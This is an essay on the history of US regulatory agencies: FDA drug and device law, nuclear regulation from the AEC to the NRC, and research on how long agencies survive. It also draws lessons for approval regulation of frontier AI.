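Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 bills to regulate food and drugs between 1879 and 1906. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, spent years uniting women's clubs, physicians, pharmacists and state inspectors behind a federal law, as Swann recounts in *FDA's Origin*. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described the filth of the meat-packing industry, then helped the Food and Drugs Act pass, and Congress also passed a meat inspection law.

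The 1906 Act regulated labels, so a company could sell a medicine without testing it or asking permission, as long as the label was not false and disclosed any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including heroin and cocaine. According to FDA's *Part I*, a chapter of the agency's official history, the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the Act did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress amended the Act the next year, but prosecutors then had to prove that the maker intended to defraud, and they lost several cases over worthless products.

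By the early 1930s the FDA wanted a new law that would, among other things, give it control over cosmetics and medical devices, ban false therapeutic claims and give it a clear right to inspect factories. The bill stalled in Congress for five years. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early anti-infective drug, dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. The law did not require safety testing, and the company had checked the liquid's taste and colour but not its safety. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) puts the deaths at 105. The FDA sent almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. Congress passed the bill in June 1938, requiring makers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

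This disaster affected the content of the law as well as its timing. FDA's *Part II* does not list approval before sale among the agency's original demands, and says that the outcry "reshaped the drug provisions". But a former FDA official writing in Asterisk says that the agency had been seeking the power to approve drugs for some time. In either case, the agency worked to stir public anger. Most of the victims were African-American men, whom newspapers largely ignored. *Power to the People or to the Professionals?* (Melnick 2011), a review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, describes how the agency drew attention to the death of a young white girl from Oklahoma.

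The 1962 law began as an attempt to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the industry in 1959 and in 1961 introduced a bill that also gave the FDA more control over drug research. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first. Meanwhile, the FDA had received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in more than 40 countries. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency acted, so Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, delayed it by returning it as incomplete and asking for better evidence. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually numbered 8,000 to 10,000 worldwide.

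The American press showed little interest until July 1962, when Kefauver's staff leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, according to the agency's historian in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The amendments became law that October. They required companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug works, and they replaced automatic approval with explicit approval by the FDA. They also required the agency to review the effectiveness of every drug introduced since 1938. The final law omitted most of Kefauver's measures to increase price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

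Critics have long noted that the remedy did not match the disaster. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had already been responsible for drug safety for more than two decades. The criticism is fair for the efficacy requirement, which came out of Kefauver's hearings, where a former drug executive had testified that some products did not work. But other parts of the law did address what had happened with thalidomide. More than 1,000 American doctors had received the drug for supposed research and had given it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, and about ten American children were born with defects as a result. The amendments tightened control over such trials and required patients' informed consent.

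The efficacy requirement was also less of a break than it appeared, because it confirmed a power that the FDA had already begun to exercise. Melnick explains that, before the law passed, FDA officials had argued that they could not judge a drug's safety apart from its intended use, and that a use counted only if the drug worked for it.

The tragedies therefore explain the timing of these laws better than their content. The bills of the 1930s and of 1961 might have stalled for years longer without the deaths, but most of their provisions came from people who had been waiting for an opportunity. The most likely exception is the 1938 requirement for approval before sale, on which the FDA's later power rests.

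### The move out of the Department of Agriculture

The FDA grew out of the Department of Agriculture's chemistry laboratory, which Congress made responsible for enforcing the 1906 Act. This arrangement soon led to conflict between Wiley and the Secretary of Agriculture over food additives. The Secretary responded by creating one board in 1907 to set enforcement policy and another in 1908 to give scientific advice. Both reduced Wiley's authority, and he resigned in 1912.

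The FDA stayed in the Department of Agriculture until June 1940. Roosevelt (1940), in *Message to Congress on Plan IV to Implement the Reorganization Act*, said its work was "unrelated to the basic functions" of the department and had been there only because there was no better place for it. The FDA moved to the new Federal Security Agency, a better fit because it dealt with health, education and welfare. The FDA changed departments again in 1953, and its current one, the Department of Health and Human Services, dates from 1980.

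A president could reverse the choice of department with a reorganisation plan, and the agency kept nearly all its legal powers when it moved. The original choice still mattered, because for over thirty years the officials enforcing the drug law answered to a secretary whose main concerns were other matters.

### Reputation and the power to refuse

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, drafted in 2007 and published in 2010, explains how the FDA, a fairly small agency, came to dominate a rich industry. Carpenter argues that "power supports the agency's reputation, and reputation feeds the power". Companies try to anticipate what the FDA wants because it can refuse their drugs. Doctors, scientists and the public trusted its refusals, so politicians hesitated to interfere, which made the next refusal easier.

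Carpenter distinguishes three kinds of power that the agency holds. It can issue orders, refuse drugs entry to the market, and define the terms in which everyone else thinks, which he calls conceptual power. The 1962 law did not say exactly what a well-controlled investigation was. Long-serving FDA scientists decided that it meant a randomised trial, in which chance determines whether a patient receives the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors know which was given. They also set out the phases a new drug must pass through. The agency helped develop clinical pharmacology, the medical specialty that runs such trials, and its reviewers came from that specialty.

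Firms also adapted to the FDA. Merck accepted the agency's approach to research, dropped weak products early and got relatively quick approvals, whereas Merrell, which had applied to sell thalidomide in the US, met much more suspicion. Other companies made "regulatory affairs" departments central to their organisations. The FDA also required research institutions to set up review boards to protect people in trials. There were eventually about 5,000 of these boards, and an institution could lose its research funding if its board displeased the agency. Pierson's theory predicts this kind of investment by outsiders, and replacing the system would waste much of it.

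The same professional culture weakened the FDA's monitoring of drugs after approval. The pharmacologists who approved drugs had more status than the epidemiologists who watched for harm afterwards, and they were reluctant to admit a mistake about a drug because they had staked their reputation on it. In 2004 the agency was slow to act on evidence that Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, caused heart attacks. The share of Americans who said the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

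Melnick objects that Carpenter explains the rise of the FDA's reputation much better than its decline. Another difficulty is that if reputation sustained the agency's power, that power should have weakened as trust fell. Carpenter thinks it did to some extent, yet companies still need the FDA's permission to sell a new drug. Reputation may explain how far the agency could stretch its authority, but the statute seems to preserve its basic power even when trust is low.

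### The 510(k) route for medical devices

Medical device regulation is a clearer case of lock-in, and the lock-in was unintended. Before 1976 the FDA generally did not review devices before sale. The Medical Device Amendments of that year sorted devices into three classes by risk and called for full approval of the riskiest, based on evidence of safety and effectiveness. But the agency first had to classify the devices already on the market. In the meantime, section 510(k) of the drug law let a company sell a new device after notifying the FDA that it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. Congress meant this as a short-term expedient, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011).

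A cleared device can serve as the comparison, or predicate, for the next one. Suppose device A was on sale before 1976 and nobody had formally tested it. The FDA clears device B because it resembles A, C because it resembles B, and D because it resembles C. Each change may be small, but D can differ greatly from A, and the FDA may never have seen trial evidence for any of them. The Institute of Medicine noted that a finding of equivalence generally requires no evidence that a device is safe or effective.

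What began as an expedient became the main route to market. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the FDA had reviewed 13,199 submissions of this kind for low- and medium-risk devices in five years and cleared 90% of them. The FDA had received 217 original applications for full approval over the same period. The chains of predicates can become long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, and finds 771 links among 477 meshes.

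Faults can pass from one device to the next along these chains. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazard and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate was dangerous or useless, the new device may be too. By one estimate, 4.3% of devices cite a predicate that its maker has recalled.

The route reinforces itself much as the Pólya urn does, because each clearance adds another device that later applicants can rely on. It is also faster and cheaper than the alternatives, so companies plan their products around it. Ending it would require trial evidence for whole families of devices that have never had any, and the FDA would need many more reviewers.

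In 2011 the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the 510(k) route with a new system covering devices before and after sale. The FDA immediately rejected the idea. Jeffrey Shuren, the head of its device centre, said that the process "should not be eliminated", as California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process* reported. Smaller reforms followed. In 2018 the agency said that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and proposed steering companies towards newer ones. It can also remove individual products from the route. In 2016 it moved surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina into the highest risk class, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling mesh for that use.

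Critics of lock-in theory ask whether a better option was visible at the time. In this case one was, because the same 1976 law contained the full approval process. Full approval would still be a heavy burden for a slightly modified, low-risk instrument, and the shortcut survived partly because it often makes sense. The stronger criticism is that Congress set no date for ending or reviewing a measure it regarded as temporary.

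### The cost of strictness and later loosening

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments had done more harm than good. His figures, reproduced in a Stanford University lecture handout, show that the average number of new chemical entities (drugs with formulas never sold before) introduced each year fell from 42 in 1951–1962 to 16 in 1963–1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion of ineffective drugs. He estimated that the sickness and death the missing drugs could have prevented had a net cost of $300–400 million a year.

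The fall is hard to dismiss because the number of new drugs had been steady for twelve years and then dropped just after the law passed. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the amendments from that of other changes. Thalidomide probably made doctors and companies more cautious, and the FDA had begun asking about efficacy before 1962, so part of the effect may predate the statute.

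Others replied that the unregulated market was a poor standard of comparison. A 1977 essay from the Cato Institute's archive observed that drug companies made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where rules were looser, than in the United States. The essay in Asterisk describes another benefit of regulation, which counts of new drugs do not capture. Some companies were already adopting randomised trials, but the FDA's demands made them standard, and doctors everywhere now rely on the results. Its author agrees that the agency's reviews have delayed treatments and that its efficacy standards have sometimes made development needlessly expensive.

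Congress never repealed the efficacy requirement, but loosened the system by layering new rules on top of it. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees towards the review of their drugs, and in return the FDA aims to decide within a set period. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) gives the original limits as twelve months for standard reviews and six for priority ones. Also in 1992, after years of pressure from people with AIDS and cancer, the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious illness go on sale if it improves a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that benefit.

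The fees helped the FDA's workforce more than double between 2008 and 2019, and the agency became the fastest drug reviewer in the world. They also made it dependent on money from the industry it regulates. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs rushed to approval before the deadline later had more safety problems, but the FDA disputed this finding.

More recent changes have come from inside the executive branch. In 2025 the FDA began offering selected companies vouchers that promise a decision in one or two months. It also lost an estimated 15% of its employees to staff cuts, and political appointees overruled its reviewers. None of these changes required Congress to amend the drug law. Undark's *How Tragedy Changed the FDA* (July 2026) still describes the agency as the gatekeeper for American medicines, but with fewer experienced staff, the FDA may examine applications less thoroughly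 under the same rules.

### Approval regulation for frontier AI

The psychologist Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum of experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence based at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA's system would be a poor fit for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

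One difficulty is defining the product. A drug has a fixed formula, a dose and a stated use, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after release, and customers use it in ways nobody listed. The harms are also more uncertain than a pill's side effects, because nobody knows the full range of what might go wrong, let alone the probabilities. Some harms could spread to people who never used the product. Responsibility is also divided among the company that trains a model, those that adapt it and those that deploy it. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but suggest that governments could first learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

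The FDA's power to refuse drugs became effective because a profession had developed a trusted way to test whether they worked, the randomised trial, and the agency then made it compulsory. AI testing does not yet have an equivalent. Thalidomide also suggests that a check at the point of sale can come too late, since the drug's American victims were harmed during what the company called research. An AI developer may likewise use a powerful model internally for months before asking to release it.

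Frequent updates to AI models would create a problem more like the one with medical devices. If every new version needed a full review, developers would press for a shorter review of versions that resemble an approved one, and an understaffed agency would have reason to agree. After ten versions, the model on sale might have little in common with the one the agency tested.

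## Nuclear power and the agency that both promoted and policed it

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed nuclear power stations and was also supposed to persuade companies to build them, a promotional role that the FDA never had. Congress created the AEC in 1946, gave it this double mandate in 1954 and abolished it in 1974.

The abolition shows that lawmakers could undo an early choice about an agency's mandate, although it took them twenty years. The technology proved harder to change. Every commercial power reactor now running in the United States uses a type of design that the navy developed for submarines in the early 1950s. The rulebook also lasted, because the AEC's staff wrote it mainly for that type and the agency's successor kept using it for decades. An agency's mandate, technology and rulebook can therefore lock in separately, for different reasons.

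### Civilian control and a double mandate

In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers run the country's atomic programme. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put five civilian commissioners in charge. Electricity had little to do with the decision, and *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history, explains that the Act emphasised weapons and secrecy and did not allow companies to use the technology commercially (Walker and Wellock, 2010).

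Congress reversed this in 1954, mainly because of the Cold War. Forecasts showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would develop it first and gain influence abroad. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and directed the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in it. The Act also required the agency to protect the public from radiation. The AEC kept its weapons programme as well, so it now had three jobs, which Walker and Wellock judge incompatible within one agency.

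Combining promotion and regulation had a practical advantage, since the government's reactor experts already worked for the AEC. Congressional staff considered a separate regulator in 1956 but advised against it, chiefly because recruiting qualified people for purely regulatory work would be hard. Lawmakers therefore knew about the alternative early on, but it was never close to being adopted.

### Promotion and safety in the same hands

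Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, questioned the agency's safety decisions while pressing it to develop reactors faster. The committee's Democratic majority wanted the government to build plants itself if companies hesitated. The AEC preferred private development and was eager to show that this approach was working. AEC commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

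The conflict became public the next year. A group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, said it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. In August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the company resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. One of the three who voted in favour said they would not ordinarily have issued the permit so early, but that waiting might delay a very important programme.

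The AEC had refused to give the panel's report to the Joint Committee unless the committee kept it confidential. The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, responded with three reforms that made the panel permanent by law, made its reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three, but Anderson attached them to an insurance bill that the agency badly wanted.

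That bill became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, which was too little for a serious accident, and General Electric said it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless Congress provided more. The Act added $500 million of government cover, a figure Anderson chose rather arbitrarily, and limited total liability to the sum of the two. Congress set the scheme to expire after ten years but has extended it several times, most recently in 2024, when it extended it to 2065, though reactor owners have taken over most of the cost. As with the 510(k) route for medical devices, an industry grew up around a temporary measure and then had reason to defend it.

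Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, but its regulatory staff grew by only about 50%. The new reactors were also much larger. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that if one of them lost its cooling water, the melting core might break through the containment building. Safety now depended on emergency core cooling, a system that floods the core with water after a pipe breaks. Yet the AEC took money from a project to test this system and spent it on the fast breeder reactor.

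In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and was heated electrically. Steam pressure blocked the incoming water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break in the system without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in so many ways that the tests could not show that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the Joint Committee, and quickly issued interim standards to avoid a public debate. News of the tests came out anyway. The AEC then held hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and its own experts disagreed in public about whether the standards were adequate.

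It is hard to tell how much the double mandate weakened the rules. The hearings led to only small, though important, changes to the interim standards, and a separate regulator would have known just as little about how large reactors behave. Walker and Wellock also credit the AEC's staff with imposing many requirements against the industry's wishes. There is stronger evidence that the mandate affected what the agency chose to fund and disclose.

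Hot water from power stations can harm fish, but the AEC said it had no legal authority over heat, and the courts agreed. When members of Congress proposed to give it that authority, the AEC opposed the bills unless coal plants faced the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would lose business. An agency with no duty to promote nuclear power would have had much less reason to worry about that. The US Commerce Department could face a similar conflict, because it both promotes American AI and houses the government's testing centre.

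### The split of 1974

In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman soon afterwards, decided not to appeal. He told an industry meeting that it should not expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles", and described the agency as a referee. Schlesinger was attempting conversion, a change in what an agency does without a new law. His approach won over some environmentalists but did not end the disputes.

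Opponents of nuclear power had been calling for a separate regulator. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for one too, but he wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. Both sides therefore expected to gain from a split. Chet Holifield, one of the Joint Committee's keenest advocates of nuclear power, sponsored the bill in the House.

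President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies began work in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the rest, and in 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy. The NRC and the Department of Energy both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

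The AEC was defended less strongly than one might expect after twenty years of increasing returns, because the people involved lost very little when it was split. Staff moved with their work, plants kept their licences, and the industry no longer needed a government agency to get it started. By then, a distrusted regulator probably also made reactors harder to sell.

### An international agency that kept both tasks

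In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto, so the plan failed.

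The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was far weaker. It grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on the peaceful use of the atom. Under its statute, it must "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes.

Nearly seventy years later, the IAEA still has both tasks. One reason is that two-thirds of its members must agree to amend its statute, and many of them value its technical help and might resent an agency that only inspected them. The conflict of interest is also milder than it was at the AEC, because the IAEA does not license power stations and a secret bomb program does not help nuclear electricity grow.

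The inspections changed considerably, however. Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that countries had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including undeclared ones. Each country decides whether to sign, and more than 130 have brought it into force. This is the kind of layering Mahoney and Thelen expect where defenders of the original rules can block changes to them. It leaves a gap, because a government with something to hide can decline to sign.

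### How the light-water reactor won

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to cool its core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Other designs use gas, liquid metal or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. When the AEC began its programme of demonstration plants in 1955, no type was clearly the most promising. According to *Nuclear Engineering International*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years.

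In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan used increasing returns to explain why light water dominated the market, although many considered it inferior to other technologies. He argued that the main cause was the US Navy's early adoption and heavy development of light water. The navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines. It also tried liquid sodium in one submarine, the *Seawolf*, but had trouble with leaks and replaced the reactor with a light-water one. By the time utilities became interested in nuclear power, engineers knew much more about light water than about its rivals. Each new plant added to that knowledge, which gave the next buyer more reason to choose light water.

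The navy was directly linked to the utilities through Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team, which built the first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, the team adapted an aircraft carrier reactor design because that was the fastest option, and had the station running in less than four years. Milton Shaw, who led the work, became the AEC's head of reactor development in 1964.

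The manufacturers then spent heavily to win the market. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete light-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money on it. Westinghouse made similar offers, and together the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But orders rose from four plants in 1965 to 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear power made up almost half of the generating capacity that utilities bought. This fits Brian Arthur's account of increasing returns, in which buyers choose the technology they expect to win.

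A simpler explanation is that careful buyers preferred light-water reactors because the design was better proven. There is evidence for this too. The United States tried other types, including a breeder reactor near Detroit that suffered a partial fuel meltdown in 1966. France had invested heavily in its own gas-cooled reactors but switched to light water in 1969, and Britain ordered a light-water plant in the 1980s. Canada stayed with heavy water, so countries could choose a different design.

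The two explanations overlap, because light water had become better proven largely through the navy's work. But it was not well proven at the size utilities were ordering. Before Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, when nobody had experience running units above about 200 megawatts. Many of the new reactors were four or five times that size.

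Cowan's case is therefore strong on how light water got ahead but weaker on whether a better design lost, because engineers' opinions of the alternatives were mostly about reactors that nobody had built in comparable numbers. In 1956 Congress narrowly defeated a bill by Holifield and Senator Albert Gore that would have provided better evidence by having the AEC build six pilot plants, each of a different design. Even if it had passed, six small government plants might not have offset General Electric's willingness to sell at a loss.

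### The rulebook that the NRC inherited

The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, licensing procedures and unresolved safety disputes, and it still operated under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Walker and Wellock argue that the NRC's safety judgements were less likely to be overridden for the sake of development. But its engineers kept the safety concerns they had developed before regulation was separated from promotion.

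Regulators had spent years studying the danger of a large pipe breaking. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a much smaller fault, a valve that stuck open, let the cooling water escape. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and cut it back sharply, and about half the core melted. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. The NRC then added rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and stationed at least two inspectors at every site.

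These additions made the rulebook longer, but it remained just as specific to light-water reactors. The main licensing rules, known as Part 50, date from the AEC and require a company to obtain a construction permit and later an operating licence. In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which allows a single combined licence. A company with another type of reactor could apply under either, but it had to work out with the NRC which requirements made sense for its design. For instance, the emergency-cooling rule limits how hot the metal tubes around the fuel may become when a reactor loses its water, but a reactor with fuel dissolved in molten salt has no such tubes.

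This uncertainty was expensive for applicants but did not make approval impossible. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the start-up Oklo for a small reactor cooled by liquid metal, saying that the company had not supplied enough information. In December 2023 it gave another company, Kairos Power, a permit to build a test reactor cooled by molten salt, the first construction permit in about fifty years for a reactor not cooled by water. The rules only partly explain this gap. American utilities ordered no new reactors of any type for decades after 1978, so the NRC had little reason to write rules for unusual ones.

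### Reform from 2019 to 2026

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the NRC to create a licensing framework for any kind of reactor. The NRC issued it in March 2026 as Part 53, calling it the first new reactor licensing framework in decades. When announcing the final rule, the agency acknowledged that its existing requirements had been designed mainly for light-water reactors. Part 53 focuses more on the safety a plant must achieve and less on the equipment it must have. It is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the two older routes remain open, which makes this another case of layering.

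| Licensing route | What it provides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 50 | A construction permit, then an operating licence | In force |
| Part 52 | A combined licence to build and operate | In force |
| Part 53 | An optional route for any type of reactor | In force since 29 April 2026 |
| Part 57 | A route for very small reactors and others with similar risks | Proposed in May 2026 |

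The ADVANCE Act of 2024 went further by addressing the NRC's mandate, requiring the agency to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should be efficient and should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The change recalled the AEC's old concern about regulating too much, though it did not give the NRC a duty to promote the industry.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The next month he dismissed one of the five commissioners, who said the dismissal was without cause. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. An executive order cannot amend the 1974 law, so the NRC's legal duties have not changed. But if its leaders come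 to measure success by the number of reactors they approve, conversion could bring back part of the double mandate that Congress ended.

The rulebook has since changed faster than at any time in decades. In July 2026, the NRC published a 553-page licensing proposal (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In September it proposed cutting requirements it considers outdated for both existing plants and new applicants. Neither proposal was final by late November.

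Two of the changes the NRC has completed affect procedures that Anderson attached to the insurance law in 1957. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a new schedule for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. These hearings often took years, and the NRC now aims to finish most of them in about a year. They will start while NRC staff are still reviewing the application, but the safety standards stay the same. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) covers another rule, which limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviewing new designs and important safety issues. The committee's chairman supports the change. Most of the reviews the committee gives up will probably be routine, though the danger at Three Mile Island came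 from a fault that experts had thought too minor to study closely.

A rule from October 2026 bears most directly on the separation of 1974. It lets a company support its application with results from a reactor that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) has already authorised and tested. According to the NRC, the executive order calls for it to concentrate on new risks and not revisit those that the other departments have dealt with. Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and explain any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one. The rule could save a lot of time, and data from a working reactor is better than a calculation. But the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power. If the NRC's reviewers seldom reopen questions that the department has settled,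 much of a new reactor's safety review will have taken place in the department that wants it built.

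## How long government agencies last

The histories of telephone, drug and nuclear regulation cannot show how often early arrangements last, because people mostly study the ones that lasted. The FCC and the FDA are familiar partly because they still exist. Even the AEC, which Congress abolished in 1974, had a successor that kept many of its rules.

This problem is called selection bias, and it can mislead badly. Suppose a country founds 100 agencies and 4% of the remaining ones close each year. After fifty years, about 87 have closed and 13 are left. A historian who studies the origins of some of these 13 will find an early decision that nobody reversed in every case, and could easily conclude that early decisions usually last. Finding the true survival rate requires a list of agencies compiled without regard to whether they survived.

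### Two counts that disagree

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the best-known early attempt in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He identified 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them still existed in 1973. The other 27, or 15%, had gone. If the same share *d* of the survivors had closed every year, then

(1 − d)⁵⁰ = 148/175 ≈ 0.846

which makes *d* about 0.0033, or a third of one per cent a year. At that rate, half the organisations would still be there after two centuries.

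*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) follows 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the government's official directory, which lists agencies that have ended as well as those still running. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis reports this as 62%, but his counts give 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Because the agencies opened at different times, a yearly rate is more informative. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about 3.8% ended in an average year, more than eleven times Kaufman's rate.

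One reason for the gap is that the two men counted different things. Kaufman's 175 organisations had already survived their early years by 1923, and all of them belonged to the executive departments, where organisations may be safer than elsewhere in the government. His method also missed anything that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, which leaves out much of the New Deal. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 federal organisations created during President Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that more than half lasted no longer than 12 years. Kaufman acknowledged that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". His rate is useful for long-established bureaus but not for new agencies.

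Kaufman and Lewis also defined death differently. Kaufman counted an organisation as dead only if it disappeared with all its parts. Lewis also counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining duties. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, reports a count of federal changes between 1933 and 1982 that found 314 outright terminations and 1,100 cases in which one organisation succeeded another.

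The period in which an agency was founded may also affect how long it lasts. Lewis points out that agencies founded before 1933 were more likely to be based on a statute, which tends to prolong an agency's life. But he suspects that early agencies also seem durable because people have forgotten the ones that closed, such as the Grain Futures Administration and the US Shipping Board.

| Source | Organisations followed | Ended | What counted as an ending |
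|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US, existing in 1923, followed to 1973 | 27 of 175 (15%) | Complete disappearance |
| Lewis | US, created 1946–1997 | 251 of 426 (59%) | Abolition, or a new name, location and function |
| Boin and colleagues | US, created 1933–1936, followed to 2007 | 47 of 63 (75%) | Abolition, merger or split |
| Glor, citing a German study | West Germany, later Germany, 1949–2006 | 22 of 140 (16%) | Leaving the register, privatisation, or a new name and location |
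| Glor | Canadian departments, 1867–2010 | 85 of 117 (73%) | Disappearance from the record, including by renaming |

The German definition was about as broad as Lewis's, yet far fewer agencies ended, so the American figures may not apply to other countries.

Whether the evidence supports a claim of lock-in depends on whether survival refers to the agency or its task. Lewis's figures show that an American agency founded since the Second World War had a good chance of losing its separate existence within a few decades. But he accepts that the federal government rarely gives up a task once a law has assigned it. A regulated company may care more about whether inspections continue than about which agency carries them out.

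### What protects an agency

Lewis found that an agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was founded. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, because an agency's defenders then had no branch of government from which to protect it. The risk more than tripled after a complete swing from one party to the other.

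Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. The US AI testing centre was founded by executive action in 2023. A president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. Part of the difference may also come from existing political support, since Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency that many of its members want.

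The New Deal organisations do not fit this pattern well. Of those that ended, 83% were closed by a president and Congress from the Democratic Party, which had founded them. The 25 created by law lasted 37 years on average and the eight created by executive or departmental order lasted less than nine, but Boin and colleagues found no significant effect of legal basis once they allowed for other differences. Many of the organisations had been set up in a hurry to deal with an emergency. The relief organisations, for instance, lasted about eight years on average and lost their purpose as unemployment fell.

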